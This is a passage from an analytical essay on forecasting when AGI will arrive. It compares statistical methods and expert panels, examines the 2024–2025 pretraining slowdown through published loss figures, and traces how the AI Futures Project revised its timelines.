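Davidson also divided AGI into several independent goals, each with its own chance of success estimated from past failures. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one goal to 6.9% with a hundred, whereas adding goals lowers a forecast made by multiplying the chances of each. Davidson had kept the chance of success in the first century roughly the same, so the extra goals only moved probability from the early decades to the later ones. He also assumed nothing about how many goals remained. The number of obstacles on a list therefore matters much less than how many are left and how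 hard they are.

The same formula can be applied to a single obstacle, but the result then depends heavily on the starting date. Suppose continual learning had a 1/10 chance of being solved in the first year of work. If serious work began in 2025, one failed year leaves a yearly chance of 1/11, or 9%. Counting from 1989, when psychologists described catastrophic forgetting, gives 37 failed years and a chance of 1/47, or 2%. A commenter on a forum copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objects to the whole method on similar grounds, arguing that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. This objection is too harsh for AI research as a whole, which has a conventional starting date, but it is fair for many individual problems.

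### Counting how long earlier barriers lasted

Optimists often respond to obstacles by pointing to earlier ones that AI has overcome. Yann LeCun's example of an object on a pushed table stood as an obstacle for less than a year, and models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to most of the points within six months. If past barriers typically lasted a few years, perhaps the present ones will too.

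To estimate the rate at which obstacles are overcome, a forecaster would list obstacles that people named in advance, record when each one was overcome, and divide the number overcome by the total number of years that all of them were open. The total has to include obstacles that are still open. Otherwise the estimate covers only the ones that turned out to be easy.

Suppose people name twenty barriers. Ten are easy, with a 30% chance of falling each year, and ten are hard, with a 2% chance. After ten years, nearly all the easy ones and about two of the hard ones have fallen. Those that fell lasted 3.4 years on average, so an estimate based only on them gives a barrier about a 29% chance of falling each year. Including the barriers still standing lowers the estimate to 9%. That is still too high for the remaining barriers, which are nearly all hard and have an average chance of about 3%.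 Half of them will probably last another thirty years or more.

In AI, the easy barriers are mostly the ones researchers can measure. A test with a score gives developers something to train for and shows when the barrier has been overcome. Good judgment and learning on the job have no such score, so they are harder to work on and likely to stay on the list of open obstacles longer.

Radiology shows the difference. In 2016 the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that by 2023 American regulators had approved about 200 algorithms for the field, yet there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists. Software had become good at finding patterns in images, which is easy to score, but radiologists also discuss their findings with other doctors and can recognise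 a rare disease after seeing one example.

It can also be unclear when an obstacle has been overcome. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions of self-driving cars going back to 1940. They judged 27 too optimistic, and the other four had not yet come due. If the obstacle was building a taxi that needs no driver, it was overcome in Phoenix in 2020, but a car that can replace human drivers generally still doesn't exist.

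*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* describes a barrier that has lasted despite years of work. AI can't learn from video nearly as well as language models learn from text. The essay objects to assuming that such problems will solve themselves, since anyone who does "might as well hand-wave all the way" and assume AGI. LeCun's V-JEPA 2 has made some progress with video, but the objection is sound. The record of fallen barriers is good evidence that the next benchmark will fall quickly, but much weaker evidence about problems without a benchmark.

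### Asking a panel

A forecaster can also ask experts to weigh the obstacles. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. It began with 339 experts (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*), and its organisers also survey superforecasters and the public.

For the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the organisers defined AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The medians are from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

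| Group | Chance that most of the panel agrees AGI exists before 2100 | Year, if so | Year AI does 8-hour software tasks with 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 2050 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 2047 | 2028 |
| Public | – | – | 2037 |

The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. On the same assumption, experts gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

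Panels like this one have underestimated how fast AI would improve on things that researchers can measure. Late in 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. It solved only five of the fifteen problems, so luck may have played a part.

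But other forecasts have missed. The median expert in LEAP's 2025 paper gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If spread evenly, that chance was about 6% a year, but the event happened within about a year. In LEAP's eighth survey wave, experts expected the longest software task that AI could do with 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos before the survey closed.

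These underestimates of benchmark progress don't necessarily mean that the 2050 forecast is too late, because the hardest obstacles to AGI may be ones that benchmarks don't measure. Experts' broader views have also been fairly stable. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked respondents to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Of those who answered both the first wave and the eighth, nine months later, 74% changed their rating by no more than one level.

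The organisers also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but their summary of the wave reports the dates and leaves out the factors. Even if it showed that most experts named continual learning as a blocker, a forecaster still wouldn't know whether another two years without continual learning should lower the chance of AGI by one percentage point or by thirty.

### Conditional trees

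A conditional tree asks for those numbers directly. The organisers choose an event that will be settled soon and ask each panellist for three probabilities: that the event happens, that AGI arrives by some date if it does, and that AGI arrives by that date if it doesn't. These have to fit together:

P(AGI) = P(event) × P(AGI if it happens) + P(no event) × P(AGI if it doesn't)

The organisers can then divide each branch again with another event, which gives the method its name.

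Suppose a panellist gives a 40% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI will learn an unfamiliar office job over six months as well as a new employee does. She puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 70% if this happens and 30% if it doesn't, so her forecast today should be 46%. If 2028 ends without it, she should lower her forecast to the 30% she set in advance.

A tree also shows which obstacles are worth watching. Suppose she gives an 80% chance that AI will pass some new mathematics benchmark by 2028, and puts AGI by 2040 at 48% if it does and 38% if it doesn't. Her forecast today is again 46%, but the benchmark result will move it by only about 3 points on average, while the result on the office job will move it by about 19.

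People find conditional questions hard, and their answers are often inconsistent. If the panellist said 60% today, she would have to change at least one of her other numbers. People are also tempted to choose events that are easy to check, which again favours benchmarks. The tree covers only the events that someone thought to include, and in 2020 few people would have thought to ask about reasoning training.

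### Choosing between the methods

Multiplying probabilities works best for large projects with a deadline, such as chip factories and power stations, where every part is necessary and past projects show how long each part takes. It works badly for a list of missing mental abilities, because one discovery might supply several of them and nobody knows whether all of them are needed.

When researchers can't tell how close they are to solving a problem, it makes sense to estimate the yearly chance of success from the number of years they have failed. A forecaster who does this for continual learning should try several starting dates and first-year chances, and say that the answer depends on them. A good measure of progress, once one exists, is more informative than the number of failed years. Counting past barriers is best for new benchmarks that resemble old ones.

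A conditional tree is the most useful of these methods for a long-range AGI forecast, because it requires the forecaster to say in advance what a setback would mean for the forecast. The other methods can supply some of the tree's numbers.

Better evidence could show which method to trust. If the obstacles listed in 2023 tend to be overcome together, multiplying their probabilities as though they were independent gives too low an overall probability. So far, the speed of learning in subjects where answers can be checked, the cost of cognitive work and the supply of chips have all improved more than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. That fits the two-world example, but three related successes during one investment boom are a weak test. Progress in robotics will be a better test because it depends less on the same advances.

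Davidson suggested testing his own method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, to see whether its probabilities would have matched what happened. Researchers could test the optimists' argument from past barriers by listing today's obstacles, including the vague ones, and having judges decide each year which have been overcome. If obstacles without a benchmark are overcome nearly as fast as those with one, the argument is much stronger than it looks now. If only obstacles with benchmarks have been overcome after five years, forecasters should expect the rest to take far longer.

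## What the pretraining slowdown of 2024 and 2025 did to the trend

In late 2024, several companies found that their newest and largest models had improved less than they expected. This began the best recent test of whether AI progress continues despite a setback. Larger pretraining runs had driven most of the progress since GPT-3, and many AGI forecasts assumed they would continue to. Companies have since published enough internal data to compare what people concluded at the time with what happened.

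### The wall debate

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had done much to persuade OpenAI to bet on scale, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At the NeurIPS conference that December he blamed the limited supply of data. Companies could keep buying more and better chips, he said, but "we have but one internet", so "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end".

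Gary Marcus, who had been saying since 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, took the reports as confirmation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "there is no wall". Satya Nadella of Microsoft said a new scaling law was emerging, in which models improve by using more computing power while they answer.

It was unclear from the reports what had gone wrong. Pretraining loss may have fallen by less than the scaling laws predicted, which would suggest a problem with the data or the engineering. Or loss may have fallen as predicted, but with less benefit to users than everyone had hoped. The second explanation would have been worse for forecasts of AGI based on scale, because it would mean that even successful training runs no longer made models much more useful. Companies kept their pretraining losses secret, so outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was right.

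### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Altman called it a "giant, expensive model" and warned that it wouldn't crush benchmarks. Andrej Karpathy, who had tried it early, estimated that it used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, and found it a little better at everything in ways that were hard to point to. Developers paid thirty times as much per word of input as for GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the model from its API within five months.

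OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models", but many users didn't see one. On the first day, a fault in the software that chose between quick and slow answers made the model seem worse than it was. Users who missed GPT-4o's manner demanded that model back, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Defenders pointed to METR's time horizon, which was still growing at least as fast as its long-run trend.

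GPT-5's reception provided almost no evidence about pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computing power to train it than to train GPT-4.5, so it didn't test whether a larger pretraining run would have worked. The real setback was GPT-4.5, which did test a larger run.

### The other route

By then OpenAI had found another way to improve its models. In September 2024, two months before the reports of a wall, it had released a preview of o1, its first model with large-scale reasoning training. During this training, the model tries many chains of reasoning on each problem, and the successful ones become more likely. It also learns to make good use of longer chains on hard problems. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

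Progress on the broad indexes accelerated while pretraining had supposedly hit a wall. Using Epoch AI's data, nostalgebraist describes the ECI's slope as roughly doubling in mid-to-late 2024 and staying about constant before and after. Epoch AI's best fit gave reasoning models both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as other models'. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. Developers also began using more computing power on each answer at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the acceleration came from the training alone.

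*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that the ECI and METR's time horizons might both have accelerated because of a shared quirk in how they are measured. Developers and test designers respond to one another, so two indexes built from similar tests can accelerate together without either being independent evidence for the other.

Epoch AI's fourth measure, an index of unusual machine-learning tasks in which the model gets five attempts and no outside tools, provides some support for this. It showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. Reasoning training more than made up for the pretraining slowdown on that kind of work, but it is much less certain whether it did so on other work.

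### The losses OpenAI published

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. AI companies usually keep such figures secret. Pachocki proposed that companies use the measure to agree on limits to the pace of development. The two earliest figures below are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others are from 机器之心. The scores are from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

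| Model | Released | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model | unreleased in November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

GPT-4.5 had a much better base model than o3, yet it scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's scores also rose without better base models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

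The table also allows a rough check on what went wrong with GPT-4.5. Under a scaling law, every tenfold increase in compute should shrink the part of the loss above the floor, E, by the same proportion. By Karpathy's rule of thumb, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was one tenfold step and GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was another. GPT-4.5's loss should therefore have been

E + (0.91 − E)² / (0.99 − E)

Pachocki expects to reach 0.68 to 0.70, so the floor is presumably below 0.68. For any floor between 0 and 0.68, the formula gives a loss of 0.84 to 0.85. The actual loss was 0.876, so the model improved about half as much as expected. That fits the first possibility, in which the training run fell short.

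The shortfall may not be real, however. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. If each new piece contains 5% more text, it is harder to predict, and an equally good model will show a loss about 0.05 higher. That is more than the roughly 0.03 by which GPT-4.5 missed its expected loss.

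### A sevenfold acceleration

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. From February to November it fell by roughly 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate. The speed-up is between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

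Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the chart as support for his long-held view that pretraining was still improving but had become boring. Mowshowitz sees little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Both descriptions are fair. The base models OpenAI released did stagnate, but the company had trained a better one, GPT-4.5, and then gone back to cheaper ones. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, only about matched GPT-4.5. So part of the flat stretch reflects what OpenAI could afford to sell, and pretraining had not reached a ceiling.

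### Why 2026 was so fast

The simplest explanation, which gw calls "the null hypothesis to beat", is that OpenAI's researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept acquiring chips during the two years when it was failing to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The curve bends at about that time. Gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to use its spare computing power for one or more further scale-ups.

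Whether two years of delayed research can explain the 0.12 fall depends on how fast pretraining would otherwise have improved. At 0.022 a year, the rate during the stall, a two-year delay would explain only 0.044 of it. But before the stall, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08 in at most about a year, and at that pace a two-year delay would explain the whole fall.

AI-assisted research is a less convincing explanation for the start of the acceleration. OpenAI must have designed and trained Spud mostly in 2025 and early 2026, when AI agents were much weaker than they are now. Grendel1209 describes roughly tenfold growth in AI use among OpenAI's researchers, but that growth began only in July. AI may well have helped with the later models, and METR thinks it caused most of the current acceleration at Anthropic.

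The third possibility is that the bend comes from the measure. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord worries it is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Ord also objects that a test on code would favour recent models, because developers now train them on more code. According to 机器之心, Kaplan points out that changes in the training recipe can also raise the loss without harming the finished model, for example a change in how the learning rate declines at the end of training.

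Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested the objection about code on 19 open-weight reasoning models. He measured their losses on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly changed with the set he used. OpenAI may have changed its training mix more than the developers of these models did, but the objection now looks weaker.

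Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published its losses on 4 December in reply to Pachocki. They also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR finds the acceleration less clear than OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. This is what we would expect if gw is right, since a company that hadn't fallen behind would have less to catch up on.

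The two companies used different test data, so a flaw in OpenAI's sample can't explain both curves. gw's account is about OpenAI's failures, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic sped up. Delayed research probably accounts for most of OpenAI's acceleration, and AI assistance or some other common cause probably contributed at both companies.

### Why capability scores did not follow

Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, accelerated at the same time as pretraining, though a sevenfold acceleration should have shown up in other measures. Techkoll summarises a possible reason that Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR gave in a note of 5 December. Models differ in how much they gain from writing at length before they answer, which benchmarks allow but loss doesn't measure. OpenAI's models have varied over time in how good they are at this relative to plain prediction.

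On this account, better use of long chains of reasoning raised scores in 2024 and 2025 while loss stayed flat, and pretraining contributed more of the gains in 2026. Total progress would then stay near its trend because one source slowed as the other accelerated. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less carefully than its reports.

The published scores fit the hypothesis but also suggest something simpler, that a given fall in loss doesn't always add the same number of points. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points. The score rose by only 27, including any gains from what OpenAI learned about reasoning training in nineteen months. Even if half of GPT-4.5's advantage came from better post-training, the lower loss alone should have added about 25 points,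 leaving only about 2 for those improvements in reasoning training.

Either the exchange rate has fallen, or the gains from a better base model and better reasoning training partly overlap, or the index compresses progress at the top of its scale. Under any of these explanations, the loss curve doesn't justify multiplying the speed of an AGI forecast by seven. OpenAI has linked some levels of loss to particular abilities, saying that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, but it did so after the fact. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment on the chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

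### Lost ground or a faster rate

If the stall was only a delay, OpenAI should return in 2026 to where the old trend would have put it, and its progress should then slow to the old rate. The table tests the first prediction by extending the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the scaling rule used above for GPT-4.5, for loss floors from 0 to 0.68. GPT-6.2 Astra's actual loss was 0.761.

| Assumed pace after GPT-4 | Expected loss by November 2026 |
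|---|---|
| A tenfold increase in compute every year | 0.67 to 0.76 |
| A fourfold increase every year, the industry's long-run rate | 0.76 to 0.80 |

The first trend line places GPT-3.5 in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, and extends the pace of improvement between them. That pace is very demanding, and GPT-6.2 Astra is behind the line or barely level with it. Against the second line, the model is level or somewhat ahead. OpenAI seems to have made up most or all of the lost ground, and its unreleased model, at 0.732, may be clearly ahead of the trend. These comparisons all depend on a single early step between two rounded figures.

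Anthropic's data are no more decisive. Its loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 and 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. A straight line through Claude 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaches 0.213 by November 2026. Anthropic's best internal model at that time had a loss of 0.225, about five months behind that line. But a line through Claude 1 and Claude 3 Opus reaches about 0.24, which would put the same internal model about a year ahead.

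The second part of the test, whether progress slows once models have made up the lost progress, has hardly begun. If the fourfold trend continues from here, the loss would fall by 0.02 to 0.04 a year. At 0.03 a year, OpenAI's public models would reach 0.70 around the end of 2028. That is the start of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. At the 2026 rate, they would reach it in about April 2027.

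If OpenAI releases the model with a loss of 0.732 by late January, the 2026 rate will have held so far. A later release would be harder to interpret, because companies now hold models back for reasons other than technical trouble, and a voluntary pause looks the same as a stall on a chart of loss over time. On 30 November, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

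### How far one method replaced another

The pretraining slowdown turned out not to matter for a forecaster who had extrapolated the ECI trend in November 2024, and pushing the forecast much later because of it would have been a mistake. A forecaster who had extrapolated pretraining loss would have been badly wrong for about two years and then roughly right again. This is the best evidence so far for the view that setbacks average out. Sutskever was right that gains from the old pretraining recipe had faded, but people who concluded that AI progress would soon fade too were wrong.

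The slowdown is weaker evidence that a replacement will turn up next time. OpenAI already had o1 when the bad news about pretraining came out, so the case doesn't show how long a search takes when no alternative is ready. Investors also kept funding AI. If they had cut funding after GPT-4.5, as governments did after the Lighthill report, reasoning training might have lacked the computing power it needed.

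One success also can't change a careful forecaster's view much. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a replacement arrives in time in 90% of such cases or in 50% of them. After this success, she should raise her probability for the 90% hypothesis from 50% to 64%.

Reasoning training also depends on pretraining. Pachocki describes the other techniques as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining, and Raschka says that pretraining supplies the knowledge that later training lets a model use. If so, reasoning training can postpone the effects of a pretraining stall but might not replace pretraining permanently. Reasoning training can also catch up with pretraining in scale only once, and in 2025 a commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* thought this catch-up would bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

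Time horizons have so far kept growing at the faster rate for longer than that prediction implied. But pretraining picked up again in early 2026, before anyone could see how long reasoning training alone would have sustained progress.

Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts each model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If those figures carry over to the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks far from certain, a permanent end to pretraining gains would cut the pace of progress roughly in half. A slowdown of that size would move a date in the 2040s by decades, so the forecasts held up so well partly because the setback ended.

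### Loss against training compute

Raschka wants to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis, which would settle much of the argument. If the 2026 models lie further along the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI only began to use computing power it had failed to use before, and progress should slow to the rate at which it can buy more. If they lie well below the old curve, with a lower loss for the same compute, better algorithms and data account for the improvement. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used modest compute, which suggests the second explanation, at least for Anthropic.

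The chart would need losses on several kinds of text, measured per character so that a new tokenizer couldn't shift the results. Companies would also have to publish the chart before they agree to any limit on loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that under such a limit a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss.

Better algorithms could still be old ideas that OpenAI had been unable to use or new ones that AI helped to find. To tell which, OpenAI could train two small models of the same size with the same compute, one using only the methods its researchers had by the end of 2024 and the other using the methods of late 2026. If the older methods produced most of the gain, the fast progress of 2026 was catching up after a long delay, and forecasters should expect it to fade. If most of the gain came from methods found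 since the summer, when AI was doing much more of the research, they should take the faster rate seriously.

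## How far forecasters moved after good and bad news

A sensible forecaster can't predict which way she will revise next, so we can use a forecaster's past revisions to test how she reacts to news, even before AGI arrives. She is probably reacting too little if her revisions keep going in the same direction, and too much if they keep reversing.

Medians also drift later as years pass without AGI, even if there is no bad news.

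### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, keeps an unusually detailed record of its changes of mind. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, whose authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The group has since made forecasts for four milestones:

- A *superhuman coder* can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply.
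- An *automated coder* is slightly less demanding. It exists when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by AGI.

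The AGI dates below come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the other dates come from the group's 2026 updates.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 | Corrected model (Lifland), discussion with Ryan Greenblatt (Kokotajlo) |
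| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | New model, progress slower than in AI 2027 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two new forecasting methods |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | about the end of 2028 | – | – |
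| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

AI 2027 depicted AGI arriving in 2027, a year its authors considered plausible and fairly likely, though it was neither author's median at the time. Several newspapers later compared 2027 with the new medians, which made the authors' change of mind look bigger than it was.

### A correction worth 27 months

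In June 2025 titotal (2025), a computational physicist, attacked the model behind the scenario in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. One version of the model extended METR's time horizon, at an 80% success rate, until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. In about 40% of the simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

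T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

This never exceeds 10T, however large n is. With T set at 4.5 months, the curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

This curve makes a forecast robust to measurement error, but for a bad reason, because the robustness comes from the curve's assumed shape. Lifland required a time horizon of ten years, which is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes if a working year has 2,000 hours. On this curve, those doublings take about 37 months. If every AI's true horizon were half as long as METR had measured, the forecast date would be less than a month later, compared with 4.5 months later on an ordinary exponential. The forecast is still sensitive to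 a slowdown. If the first doubling took 7 months, the total would rise from 37 months to 57.

Titotal also fitted two curves to METR's eleven data points. Both matched the past closely, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. A forecaster could not have determined which to use from the data available in 2025.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admitted a bug in how the model calculated AI's effect on the speed of research. Correcting it moved the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. All the corrections together, including those prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the group's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The group still defended the accelerating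 curve, arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by METR's definition.

The correction moved the model's date by 27 months without any news about AI. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder had been 2030 all along, because he suspected that the model contained mistakes he hadn't found. That was good judgment, and it meant the bug should have changed his forecast much less than the model's. He still delayed his AGI median by two years in July, citing the corrections and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

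### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Kokotajlo kept his median AGI forecast at 2027 from the end of 2022 until January 2025. He moved it to 2028 in February, mainly because of an argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work. He suspected that the pretraining slowdown had made him more receptive to that argument. By November his median was 2030, because progress had been slower than in the scenario.

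The group's new model in December pushed dates later again. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, attributes one to two years of the delay to the first model's failure to account for research getting harder as people use up the easy ideas. This was another correction to the model rather than a response to disappointing results.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace when averaged over categories of prediction, and 75% when averaged over individual predictions. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, the speedup AI gave to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted.

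Two months later, the forecasters moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast growth in time horizons, and that METR's new task set showed a faster trend than the old one. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

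The best 80% time horizon that April was about 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Reaching three working years from there takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one working year cuts about six more months. By this rough calculation, about three quarters of the reduction came from measurements and a quarter from Kokotajlo's impression of one model. His actual median moved by less than the combined 24 months or so because his model lets growth accelerate.

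In August the group added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second assumes that the speed-up factor minus one grows exponentially (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the factor minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The factor minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

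All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, and he became somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs to all three, which weakens the agreement as evidence, and the group admits he may have been unconsciously biased. The second method's date would be almost two years later if programmers were only 1.04 times as fast, which is his lower bound.

Lifland's August forecast was much less certain than it looks in the table. He gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. A forecaster with a range that wide should expect large revisions.

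### The November revision

Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's early November assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This measure had been the furthest behind AI 2027 in February, but was now five months ahead. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

Within a week the group had revised its forecasts. All its forecasters now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the superhuman researcher about a year earlier. Lifland's forecast changed more. In August he had expected an automated coder in January 2030, and twelve weeks later he expected the superhuman researcher, a harder milestone,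 at least two years before that.

Lifland and colleagues reached their dates partly by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Relying on the few simulations that happened to match the surprise is risky. Suppose a forecaster had 80% confidence in a model that gave the speed-up a 4% chance, and thought the speed-up had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. After learning of the speed-up, she should have only about 35% confidence in the model and put more weight on other methods, as the group partly did. The group also looked for what was wrong with the model but came to no strong conclusion.

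The surprise may also be smaller than it seems, because the model's 4% applied to the true speed-up, which METR could only estimate. At the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, AI's own contribution would be a factor of only 1.24.

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz says the group moved in the right direction but that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is still somewhat less likely than not. He worries that some people are overreacting, but he also thinks many of the revisions were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months.

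The record shows signs of both underreaction and overreaction to news. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his AGI median earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031, which suggests that he was reacting too slowly to progress. He and Kokotajlo then moved their dates later for most of a year and reversed the change in 2026. Kokotajlo's AGI median was 2028 in April 2025, and by November 2026 his group gave roughly even odds of AGI before 2028, which is about where he would have been if he had ignored all the news in between.

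### Metaculus and the expert panel

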